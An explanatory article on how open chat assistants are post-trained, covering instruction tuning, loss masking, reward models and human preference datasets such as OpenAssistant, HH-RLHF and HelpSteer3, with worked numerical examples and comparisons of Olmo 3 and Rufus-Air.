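# Building open chat assistants with reward models and human feedback, and comparing their answers

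## Background: from a text predictor to an open chat assistant

A chat assistant is a language model that answers questions and carries out requests in conversation. It is open if anyone can download and run its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers make such a model in two phases. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can only continue a text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, first with example conversations, then with judgements of which of two answers is better, and in recent years also with tasks whose answers a program can check.

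### What a base model does with a question

Language models read and write text as *tokens*. A token is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining goes through existing text and adjusts the model's parameters to make each actual next token a little more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining a family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. To generate text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

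Pretraining does not specifically train a model to answer questions. Given the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?", a base model may continue with another question, as on a page of frequently asked questions ("Should I keep tomatoes in the fridge?"), or with a forum reply ("Same here, mine goes hard overnight"). Both are plausible continuations, but neither answers the question. A correct explanation is also plausible, so the model will sometimes produce one, but it may also repeat a popular mistake about bread, because pretraining rewards whatever people tend to write.

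Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Users can narrow the gap by putting several solved examples before their question (a "few-shot" prompt), which makes another answer the most likely continuation. An assistant has to work without such examples. It must treat the user's text as a request, keep to any constraints in it, stop when it has finished, and avoid making things up. Ouyang and colleagues want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, terms they take from earlier work. These aims can conflict, and OpenAI warned at the time that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse.

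### The terms, with one example

Suppose a model gives two answers to the bread question:

- Answer A: "Cold makes the starch in bread crystallise faster, so the crumb turns firm. Keep bread at room temperature, or freeze it."
- Answer B: "Bread goes stale because it dries out. The fridge holds the moisture in, so bread keeps longer there."

Answer B is fluent but wrong, and a person who compares it with answer A picks A. The prompt, with A marked "chosen" and B marked "rejected", forms a *preference pair*. The pair records only which answer the person preferred, not why or by how much.

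The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over whole answers. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens, the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 has probability 0.04, the product of the three. Real answers have hundreds of tokens, which makes the product tiny, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Training on preferences moves probability from answers like B to answers like A.

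The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training began. In a made-up example, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.04 and B 0.08, while the trained policy gives A 0.08 and B 0.02. Training has doubled A's probability and cut B's to a quarter. Developers limit how far these ratios move from 1, because a policy that drifts far from its starting point can write odd text that scores well but isn't helpful.

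Scores come from a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number. It is trained on preference pairs to give the chosen answer the higher number, for example 1.8 for A and 0.3 for B. Only the difference between the two numbers matters, so adding ten to both would change nothing. Reinforcement learning uses a reward model because it samples many thousands of fresh answers, far more than a team of people could read during training.

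A *win rate* is the share of comparisons that a model wins against a particular opponent, counting each tie as half a win. It means little unless the opponent is named. If judges compare two models on 100 prompts and the first wins 55, loses 35 and ties 10, its win rate against the second is 60%.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI combined these pieces into a general-purpose assistant with InstructGPT, a set of models built on its 2020 base model, GPT-3. Researchers had already used the same method for narrower tasks such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, selected through a screening test, and proceeded in three steps.

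1. *Demonstrations.* For about 13,000 prompts, the contractors wrote the answer they would want to see. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. For the bread question, a contractor would write something like answer A.
2. *A reward model from rankings.* For about 33,000 prompts, models produced several answers each and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers holds six pairs. The researchers trained the reward model to predict which answer in a pair a contractor would prefer.
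3. *Reinforcement learning.* For about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all, the policy wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out an earlier version of the model in OpenAI's web interface. The raw GPT-3 handled plain instructions badly, so people rarely sent it any, and the contractors had to write the first prompts themselves.

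Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85% of comparisons (± 3 points). That figure fell to 71% (± 4) when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, so the prompt closed only part of the gap. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summaries, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Measures of social bias did not improve significantly. Scores on some standard language tests fell, but the researchers reduced this loss by mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training.

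The people who judged the models were largely the same people whose preferences were used to train them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also tested the models with new contractors who had produced no training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This suggests that the models had not overfit to the preferences of the original 40 individuals. It is weaker evidence about the preferences of the wider public, because the new contractors came from the same two staffing sources as the first group, as OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains. Ouyang and colleagues claim alignment only to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves.

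The extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and OpenAI took this to mean that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. People who build these models still disagree about this interpretation. Post-training has grown a great deal since then, so the 2% figure is out of date.

Developers also follow the three steps less closely than before. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2 until mid-2026, discusses the steps in *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a podcast episode from his newsletter, Interconnects. In public recipes, developers now use few human-written demonstrations. They still use reward models, but no longer as the main target of reinforcement learning. Lambert guesses that human preference data probably remain somewhere in the process, but that machine-made data play a larger role.

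### Open-weight and fully open models

OpenAI published a paper about InstructGPT and sold access to the model. Outsiders could send it prompts, and that was all.

Researchers can do much more with an *open-weight* model. They can run it on their own machines, measure it under controlled conditions, inspect its internals and train it further. But they cannot see the text it learned from, which makes some results hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher applies reinforcement learning on mathematics to an open-weight model and its test scores go up. The model may have learned to reason better, or it may have seen the test questions during pretraining, in which case the new training only helps it recall memorised answers. Ettinger and colleagues point to studies in which spurious rewards raised scores as effectively as real ones. *Contamination*, the presence of test questions in the training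 data, explains this much more easily than learning does, but nobody outside the developer can settle the question while the data stay hidden. Some developers also withhold the base model. Alibaba, for instance, released its assistant Qwen 3 32B without the base model, so outsiders cannot measure what post-training added.

A *fully open* model comes with its weights, training data, code and recipe. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released the exact data mixes for every stage and the larger pools it drew them from (9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone). It also released copies of the model saved partway through training, the training logs, and the code for preparing data, training and evaluation. An outsider can search the data for a test question, trace a chain of reasoning back to the text it may have come from, or restart training from one of the saved copies with one thing changed.

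Even here, money and data impose limits. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the larger Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 graphics processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour, so most outsiders will repeat one stage rather than the whole process. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Lambert's announcement of the models, Ai2 distilled its post-training recipes from a variety of leading models, some of them closed. Distilling means training one model on the output of another. Although anyone can read the resulting text, how the closed models produced it cannot be inspected. If a closed model had memorised a test question, that question could pass into Olmo 3 in a paraphrase that no text search would find.

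### From Alpaca to Rufus-Air

The first open assistants of 2023 learned by imitating OpenAI's models. In March, a Stanford group built Alpaca by training LLaMA, a base model that Meta had shared with researchers, on 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. Vicuna followed within weeks, trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, and its developers used GPT-4 to grade its answers. OpenAssistant instead had volunteers write and rank conversations. In October, Hugging Face released Zephyr, trained on pairs of answers that GPT-4 had judged. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. Ai2 then used the same approach for Tülu 2, at 70 billion parameters. Within a year, open developers had replaced contractors with volunteers and OpenAI's models, and the reward model with DPO.

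They still lagged behind companies in post-training. Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the aim of Tülu 3, in the autumn of 2024, was to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3 while starting from Meta's base model. This made for a fair comparison, since only the post-training recipe differed. Ai2's *Tülu 3 opens language model post-training up to more tasks* (2024) linked to the models, the report, the data and the code. Ai2 described fine-tuning data on its project page as the most important piece of the puzzle and often the least transparent. However, Tülu 3 applied its open recipe to an open-weight base model whose pretraining data Meta had not released.

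Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025, closed that gap with competitive performance. It comes in 7 and 32 billion parameter sizes, built on base models that Ai2 trained itself. The Think versions write out their reasoning before they answer, the Instruct versions answer directly and briefly, and the RL-Zero versions are for research on reinforcement learning without the earlier post-training stages. On the developers' own test suite, the strongest version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, comes close to Qwen 3 32B. It scores higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9) and lower on the programming test LiveCodeBench (83.3 against 90.2). Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days of the original 32B run. That share is of elapsed time and includes repeated trial runs, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 2%, but it does suggest that post-training now takes a larger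 share of development.

Amazon introduced Rufus-Air in September 2026 (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It is built on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight base model by the Chinese company Z.ai. The base model has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Training has eight stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The roughly 9 million example conversations come from 17 public datasets, and Amazon commissioned no new human labels. Z.ai has its own assistant built on the same base, which allows another clean comparison. By Amazon's measurements, Rufus-Air beats Z.ai's assistant on every reported test except creative writing, where it scores 53.0 against 60.3.

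Amazon's title calls this an open recipe, but only some of the materials are available to download. Chang and colleagues give download locations for the 17 datasets, along with their filters, training settings and results for each stage. They don't give download locations for the finished model, the prompts they assembled for reinforcement learning, or their in-house adaptations of the training software. A well-equipped outsider could rebuild the first stage closely but could only approximate the later ones, because the prompts are partly crawled and partly synthetic. One of the 17 public datasets also forbids commercial use.

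### Who still publishes whole recipes

Few developers publish their post-training recipes in full. Chang and colleagues write that these recipes are "still reported thinly", and the exception they name, Tülu 3, was almost two years old by then. In his farewell post, Lambert judged that fully open recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further. Both have an interest in saying so, since each is arguing for the kind of work they do, but Lambert gives specific reasons. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Nvidia now train separate specialist models for mathematics, code and other areas, then distil them into a single assistant. That takes an organisation large enough to run many projects at once. Olmo 3 kept the three stages of Tülu 3, which Lambert attributes largely to the size of the team.

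These companies do publish technical reports that give the order of the stages and the broad method, but seldom enough detail to repeat the work. Individual parts are easier to get; for example, two of the datasets in Rufus-Air are Nvidia's. Other groups released fully open models in 2025, including Stanford's Marin, the Swiss Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2. Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who both worked on Olmo 3, left Ai2 in mid-2026. Lambert writes that he never got another large post-training project started after Olmo 3, though colleagues there continued with other work. Of the two detailed recipes, Rufus-Air is more recent and Olmo 3 is more complete.

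## Instruction tuning: teaching the model to answer

Instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, teaches the base model to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. It is also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because each example contains the answer the model should give. The model still predicts the next token, but it now trains on conversations, and only the assistant's tokens count toward the training objective.

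### Turning a conversation into one text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so a program has to join the messages in a conversation together. It does this according to a *chat template*, which puts a marker before each message to show whose turn it is and another where the message ends. Besides user and assistant messages, there can be a system message, with standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant, and tool messages, with the output of a program such as a search engine.

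When a user later asks a question, the software formats it with the same template and appends the marker that opens an assistant turn. In training, an answer always followed that marker, so the model continues with an answer. The software stops generating text when the model produces the end marker.

A base model may have no such markers. In the company blog post *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri adapted a small Llama 3.2 base model on one machine with eight graphics processors. Siri assigned unused special tokens in the model's vocabulary to the markers of ChatML, an existing template. Amazon had less to do for Rufus-Air because GLM-4.5-Air-Base already came with a chat format.

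Making 17 datasets consistent was the harder job. Chang and colleagues converted every record to one scheme of roles, repaired malformed reasoning markers and unfinished last turns, and removed records with no assistant response. For tasks that involve tools, they kept together all the reasoning, tool calls and tool results that led to a response. They deleted the assistant's reasoning from earlier exchanges and trained only on what followed the latest user request, so a long dialogue yielded several examples, one for each completed response.

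### The loss, with four tokens

Write the formatted conversation as tokens $z_1,\dots,z_N$, and give each token a mask value $m_t$, which is 1 if the assistant wrote the token and 0 otherwise. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters, training minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the assistant's tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_{t} m_t}\sum_{t=1}^{N} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

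Suppose the user from the bread example follows up with "Sliced?" and the assistant answers "Yes". Without the role markers, the exchange is four tokens long. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Written by | Probability $p$ | $-\ln p$ | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced | user | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| ? | user | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Yes | assistant | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| (end marker) | assistant | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 |

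Only the last two rows count, so the loss is (0.69 + 0.22) / 2, or about 0.46. Without the mask it would be 1.51, and the user's two tokens would account for 85% of the total, mostly because "Sliced" was so hard to predict. The model still reads the user's tokens, since the probability of "Yes" depends on them, but training doesn't teach it to produce them.

The loss has to include the end marker, or the model would never learn when to stop. Training pushes hardest on the tokens the model found unlikely. The model computes a token's probability $p$ from a score, and training pushes that score up in proportion to $1-p$. "Yes", with a probability of 0.5, gets a push of 0.5, and the end marker, with a probability of 0.8, gets 0.2.

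### Rufus-Air's nine million examples

Rufus-Air's training mix contains 9.01 million examples and 44.5 billion tokens, after Amazon removed examples that overlapped with test questions. Only 27.0 billion of the tokens (61%) count towards the loss, because system messages, user turns and tool output are masked. Chang and colleagues divide the mix into six categories. The last column below gives the average number of counted tokens per example.

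| Category | Examples | Share of examples | Counted tokens | Share of tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent (using tools) | 3,568,388 | 39.6% | 3.84 billion | 14.2% | 1,100 |
| General chat | 1,599,070 | 17.7% | 3.30 billion | 12.2% | 2,100 |
| Science and technology | 1,359,334 | 15.1% | 2.37 billion | 8.8% | 1,700 |
| Maths | 1,146,108 | 12.7% | 7.96 billion | 29.4% | 6,900 |
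| Code | 792,807 | 8.8% | 4.25 billion | 15.7% | 5,400 |
| Coding agent | 549,222 | 6.1% | 5.32 billion | 19.7% | 9,700 |

Maths and coding-agent data make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the counted tokens, because maths examples contain long chains of reasoning and coding-agent examples record many steps of software work. General-agent examples have fewer counted tokens because tool calls are short and tool output isn't counted.

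The loss for Rufus-Air averages over tokens, not examples, so an average coding-agent example carries about nine times the weight of a general-agent one. Most of the examples teach tool use, but maths has the largest total weight in the loss.

### What the training run cost and achieved

The run went through the whole mix three times (three *epochs*). It took about 13 days on 64 machines, or nodes, with eight H200 processors each, for a total of roughly 832 node-days. This stage was the most expensive of those whose cost Amazon could account for. It would cost about $320,000 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ai2 assumed for its older H100s.

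The loss fell from 0.84 at the first step to 0.42 at the end of the first epoch, 0.38 at the end of the second and 0.34 at the end of the third. This means the probability the model gave a typical assistant token rose from 43% at the start to 66% after one epoch and 71% after three. But its scores on tests of maths, science and instruction following levelled off within the first epoch. After that, the model mostly got better at predicting text it had already seen. Chang and colleagues continued with the copy saved at step 3,799 of 7,112, so they didn't use the results of nearly half the run.

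Siri warns that the opposite can also happen, with test scores still improving after the loss has flattened. Either way, the loss is a poor guide to when to stop training, so developers have to test the saved copies of the model.

The copy that Amazon kept compares well with Z.ai's assistant, which shares its base model and had already gone through reinforcement learning:

| Test | What it measures | Z.ai's assistant | Rufus-Air after SFT |
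|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | obeying checkable instructions, such as length limits | 83.0 | 88.3 |
| IFBench | the same, with unfamiliar kinds of instruction | 33.6 | 57.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | expert-written science questions | 73.9 | 68.2 |
| AIME 2025 | competition maths | 84.2 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2026 | competition maths | 86.5 | 90.0 |

The gap on IFBench is far too large to be noise. The gap on AIME 2026 could be noise, since each AIME has only 30 problems and repeated runs of the same copy on AIME 2025 differed by 4.6 points.

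### Who writes the answers

Early assistants drew on contractors, volunteers, shared chats and stronger models. Current recipes get most answers from stronger models, while people still supply many of the questions. For 12 of Rufus-Air's 17 datasets, Chang and colleagues name at least one model that generated answers, most often DeepSeek-R1, versions of Alibaba's Qwen and QwQ, or OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. People mostly contribute the tasks, such as competition problems and software issues from GitHub.

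Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7B Think version of Olmo 3 on 2.27 million examples. Only 4% of these use prompts from OpenAssistant (6,800) or WildChat, a collection of real users' chats (83,000). Even for these, they kept only the prompts and had DeepSeek-R1 write new answers with reasoning.

Developers use models to write training examples for practical reasons. Few people would write 6,900 tokens of reasoning for one maths problem, let alone do so a million times. A model can also answer the same question repeatedly, which lets developers pick the good attempts. For a set of programming tasks, Ettinger and colleagues had QwQ-32B write up to 16 answers each and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For prompts with checkable constraints, they kept only answers that a program had verified. This filtering can make the examples more accurate than the model's average answer.

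Answers borrowed from other models come with unwanted material, so Ettinger and colleagues removed answers that mentioned other developers or their models' cut-off dates, repetitive answers, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values. Many chats from real users were greetings or requests for pictures, which a text model can't draw. Removing some of these visibly improved the model's behaviour in informal tests.

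### Does imitation pass on ability, or only style?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) made the best-known objection to training on a stronger model's answers, which is that the student picks up the teacher's style much more than its ability. This is plausible given the training loss, because tone and layout recur across many tokens in every example, while a particular fact may occur only once. If the base model doesn't know the fact, it can learn the answer's confident tone more easily than the fact itself.

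The evidence from Siri's small model is consistent with the objection. SFT raised its IFEval score from about 0.15 to 0.46, but only slightly improved its scores on GPQA (0.26 to 0.27) and school maths problems (0.34 to 0.36). The big gain in maths, from 0.02 to 0.34, came one stage earlier, when Siri trained the model on 35 billion tokens of reasoning and instructions, compared with 2.5 billion for SFT. Part of that gain may reflect better answer formatting, since the scoring program looks for a final number. Still, the earlier stage was also imitation, with much more text and more reasoning in it.

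Rufus-Air's results are harder to reconcile with the objection. After SFT alone, it scores about 90% on AIME, where only the final answer counts, not the style. Chang and colleagues call SFT "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up". Their evidence doesn't quite show this, because they compare the result with Z.ai's assistant and not with the base model. The base model may already have had some of the mathematical ability but lacked a usable format for it.

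A trial with Olmo 3 separates style from ability better. Ettinger and colleagues trained an early version of the 7B Instruct model, which answers without written-out reasoning, with and without a first round of SFT on reasoning examples. The extra round raised its score on the MATH test from 60.3 to 65.9 and on GPQA from 29.7 to 34.4. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests, the score only rose from 27.0 to 27.1. If imitation mainly passed on style, the AlpacaEval score should have risen more than the other two.

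What the student learns seems to depend on what the examples show. A short answer shows a conclusion and a tone, while a long one can also show how to get there. After SFT, the 32B Think version of Olmo 3 scored 66.2 on AIME 2025 and the Instruct version 8.2, although both go back to the same base model. Later training brought Instruct to 57.9, so the base model was capable of much more than its first short answers suggested. (Think also has an advantage in the test itself, because it can work on a problem at length before answering.)

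Imitation has limits, though. When Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think further on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, the model's performance got worse. They took this as a sign that it was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation. The same answers became useful again when the team paired them with worse ones and trained the model on the contrast.

### A thousand examples or nine million

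LIMA, a 2023 model tuned on about a thousand carefully chosen examples, became the standard argument for quality over quantity. Developers have since moved to larger datasets. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model from the chip maker AMD. The model has only 3 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the larger Olmo 3, but was tuned for three epochs on 2.3 million examples, about as many as Olmo 3 Think received.

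The data is less varied than these totals suggest. Olmo 3's largest source has 753,000 maths examples but only about 47,000 distinct questions, because each question appears 16 times with different answers.

Base models have also changed, and some are now pretrained partly on instruction data. The second phase of Instella's pretraining included several collections of conversations and instructions, and Ai2 put instruction and reasoning data into the later part of Olmo 3's pretraining. A base model trained on such data should need fewer examples during instruction tuning to learn to answer properly. A result about how few examples are enough may therefore hold only for the base model tested.

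The experiments behind Olmo 3's mix don't settle the question, because none of them varied the number of examples while keeping the mix the same. Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 of one other kind, so amount and content changed together. Two of their trials come closer to testing quality, because they replaced the programming examples instead of adding more. With a set from Nvidia, the score on MBPP+, a test of short programming tasks, dropped from 34.7 to 26.2. With Ai2's own Python set, it rose to 37.8. The choice of programming examples alone thus made a difference of almost 12 points, though both sets lowered the average over all nine tests, from 39.2 to 34.5 with Nvidia's and 36.9 with Ai2's.

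Rufus-Air's scores stayed flat after the first epoch, which suggests that a smaller mix might have done as well on the tests Amazon tracked. Those tests don't cover tool use, the largest category by number of examples, so it remains unclear whether the mix needed nine million examples. A few good examples may be enough to teach a model to answer. The stronger argument for large sets is that they can cover more skills, since the Olmo 3 trials also show that skills improve unevenly when the examples cover only some of them.

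### Common mistakes and how they show

A narrow mix shows up as good scores on the skills it covers and poor or falling scores on others. These are some of the trials by Ettinger and colleagues for the Think models:

| Training examples | IFEval | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (chat) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 reasoning examples | 35.7 | 35.4 | 19.0 | 74.6 |
| + precise instructions | 70.4 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 74.5 |
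| + WildChat and OpenAssistant | 48.8 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 74.0 |
| + safety | 40.9 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 74.2 |
| + verified answers from a mixed reasoning set | 53.4 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 82.0 |

Training on examples of precise instructions nearly doubled the IFEval score but lowered the programming score by ten points. In similar trials for the Instruct models, adding maths examples raised the MATH score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered IFEval from 61.7 to 54.0. Testing only the targeted skill would have missed these losses. Because nearly every set helped on at least one test, Ettinger and colleagues put a portion of each into the final mix.

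A template error occurs when the software formats a user's question with different markers from those used in training. The model may then fail to stop, print role markers in the middle of an answer, or write tool calls that the software can't read. Test scores can drop even though the model's parameters haven't changed. Ettinger and colleagues found a single format for all tool descriptions and tool calls "crucial for stable and high-quality tool-use behavior". Siri also reports that template quality strongly affected the results, though without a controlled comparison.

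Unmasked user turns are easier to miss because the loss still goes down. It will start higher than expected, as in the four-token example, and the finished model may answer a question and then write the user's next message. The damage could be worse for a model that uses tools. In Rufus-Air's mix, 39% of the tokens lie outside the counted assistant text, many of them tool output, and a model trained on those tokens would learn to make up search results instead of waiting for them. Chang and colleagues report no run without the mask, so the size of the effect is unclear. A developer can check the formatting and mask in a few minutes by printing one formatted example token by token, with the mask value beside each, and comparing it with the text the software sends when someone uses the model.

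## Collecting judgements of which answer is better

Instruction tuning only gives a model a good answer to imitate for each prompt. Preference data add information about which of two passable answers people would rather have and what a worse answer looks like. Anyone who collects these data has to decide who will judge, what form the judgements will take, and whose answers to include.

Developers have used volunteers, paid annotators, users of public chat platforms and other language models as judges. The simplest task is to pick the better of two answers. Ranking several answers at once yields more pairs of compared answers for the same amount of reading. Rating each attribute separately records some of the reasons for a judgement. In the bread example, an annotator might give answer B five out of five for clarity but only one for correctness.

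The answers can come from the model in training, from other models or from people. OpenAssistant took its answers from people, which may have reduced the benefit of its rankings.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the web app that more than 13,500 volunteers used to contribute 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

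The app stored conversations as trees. An opening prompt forms the root, several people reply to it as the assistant, and others reply to those replies as the user. Any path down from the root is a possible conversation. Volunteers did one small task at a time, such as writing a prompt, writing a reply, labelling a message for spam and quality, or ranking the replies to a message. If someone left, the project lost only one message rather than a whole conversation. Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Most of the 66,497 trees are therefore a single prompt still waiting to be chosen, and 10,968 are complete.

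The guidelines asked volunteers to rank replies by accuracy and helpfulness, not by length. Volunteers were to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct one but above a false one. Contributors earned points partly from how others ranked their replies, and moderators banned those who pasted in text from ChatGPT. Kilcher and colleagues warn that some of that text probably remains.

Several people ranked each set of replies, and they often disagreed. To merge their rankings, the project used a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule also called "ranked pairs". Suppose nine volunteers rank replies A, B and C (the votes are invented):

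- four choose A, B, C;
- three choose B, C, A;
- two choose C, A, B.

B beats C by 7 votes to 2, A beats B by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The method goes through these results from the largest majority to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It keeps B over C and A over B, skips C over A, and gives the order A, B, C. The merged ranking doesn't record that five of the nine volunteers preferred C to A.

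Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The survey went out on the project's Discord chat, so it may not describe all 13,500 contributors. But a small number of very active users produced much of the data, which gave their tastes extra weight.

### What the rankings did for the model

The project trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

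| Test | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Elo (comparisons with other assistants) | 979 | 1068 |
| Average of seven language-understanding tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one side wins. By the standard formula, a lead of 89 points means winning about 63% of the time. This gain came with a loss in programming and almost no change elsewhere.

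The Elo gain calls for some caution, because a model can evidently rate well in these comparisons without being good at programming. Another OpenAssistant model, based on Falcon 40B, scored 1192 in the same rating system, above ChatGPT's 1110, but it scored 0.09 on the HumanEval programming benchmark, where ChatGPT scored 0.72.

InstructGPT had improved more evenly. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from whose answers people ranked. OpenAI's contractors ranked answers from OpenAI's own tuned model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked messages that people had written. The project was already collecting those rankings to control quality and filter spam, so it reused them. The reward model learned to tell better human replies from worse ones, but it was then used to score a language model's replies, which have different faults. For example, a person who doesn't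 know the answer may write two vague lines, while a model may write five tidy paragraphs that include an invented fact.

This is plausible, but the project did not test it in the paper, which lists ranking its own model's answers as a future plan. The loss in programming could also have another cause, since InstructGPT's scores fell on some standard tests too, even though its reward model was trained on the right kind of answers.

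### HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and Arena Human Preference

Anthropic released HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") in 2022. Crowdworkers saw two responses from a model and picked the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic selected workers for their writing and the quality of their conversations, guessing that such people would also judge well. It didn't filter them by agreement, and later found that they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time.

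*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller, more tightly controlled dataset from Nvidia, with 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from real users' chats and the answers from 17 models. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and multilingual questions to fluent speakers. Three to five annotators judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and gave a short reason. They also rated each answer for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They were instructed to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the data offer little guidance on these topics, where bad answers can be especially harmful.

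Arena Human Preference contains votes by users of the Arena platform, who put their own questions to two unnamed models and choose between the answers. Amazon considered all three datasets for Rufus-Air, and Chang and colleagues give the sizes and lengths below. They calculated the average lengths after removing empty and otherwise broken answers.

| | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer3 | Arena Human Preference |
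|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in Amazon's copy | 112,052 | 38,459 | 84,402 |
| Left after Amazon's filter | 75,815 | 29,506 | 53,502 |
| Judges | crowdworkers | screened, paid annotators | platform users |
| Tokens per chosen answer | 79 | 439 | 1,055 |
| Tokens per rejected answer | 73 | 373 | 624 |
| Reported agreement | about 63%, with researchers | weighted kappa 0.890, after filtering | none, as one user votes on each comparison |

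In the Arena data, the chosen answers are 69% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 18% in HelpSteer3 and 8% in HH-RLHF. Users may like length for its own sake, or stronger models may write longer answers. These averages can't separate the two explanations, and a reward model trained on the votes can't easily do so either.

In 2026, Amazon used the prompts from HH-RLHF, the oldest of the three datasets, but none of its labels. It used an existing reward model to score new answers instead, though the scores were less reliable for HelpSteer3's harder prompts.

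### What agreement figures measure

The 63% for HH-RLHF and the 0.890 for HelpSteer3 are not on the same scale. Two people who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If chance agreement is 50%, then 63% agreement gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.26. Wang and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which also accounts for how far apart two ratings are. Two annotators who both favour the second answer, one slightly and one strongly, lower the score much less than two who strongly favour opposite answers.

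HelpSteer3's figure of 0.890 also describes filtered data. If four annotators give −2, +1, +2 and +2, the procedure keeps the three scores closest to each other, dropping the −2, then averages them to 1.67 and rounds the result to 2. If the three closest scores are still more than two points apart, it discards the whole comparison. This leaves cleaner training data, but the figure partly reflects the filtering. Wang and colleagues list the filter among the reasons for the high figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control.

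Even experts disagree about which answer is better. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found 77% agreement between researchers and paid labellers, and only 73% among the researchers. They had trained the labellers closely and kept in touch with them throughout.

Crowdworkers agree more often when the questions are clearer. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), they agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately on the same kind of material, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. With a single question, each worker had to decide alone how much to mark down a useful answer for being risky.

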